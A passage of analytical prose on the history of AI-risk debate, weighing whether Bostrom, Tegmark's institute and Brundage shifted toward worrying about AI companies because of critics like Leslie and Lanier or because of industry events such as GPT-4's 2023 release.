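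The timing of the later changes fits events in the industry better than it fits the criticism. Most of the critics wrote between 2014 and 2021, and Tegmark's institute began to denounce unelected tech leaders in 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. By then, a few companies were clearly leading AI development. Bostrom defended open global investment largely as a practical arrangement for a world in which advanced AI might arrive soon and companies were already building it. The authors may have absorbed the critics' arguments without saying so, but they would have had reason to worry more about AI companies in 2023 even if nobody had criticized their books.

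Brundage accepted the danger, so he also had less to dispute with Bostrom than Leslie or Lanier did. Lanier thought the whole idea of AI was close to a fraud. An author who believed in the danger could answer Leslie and Lanier by arguing that it was real, as Russell did on Edge, without addressing their arguments about power.
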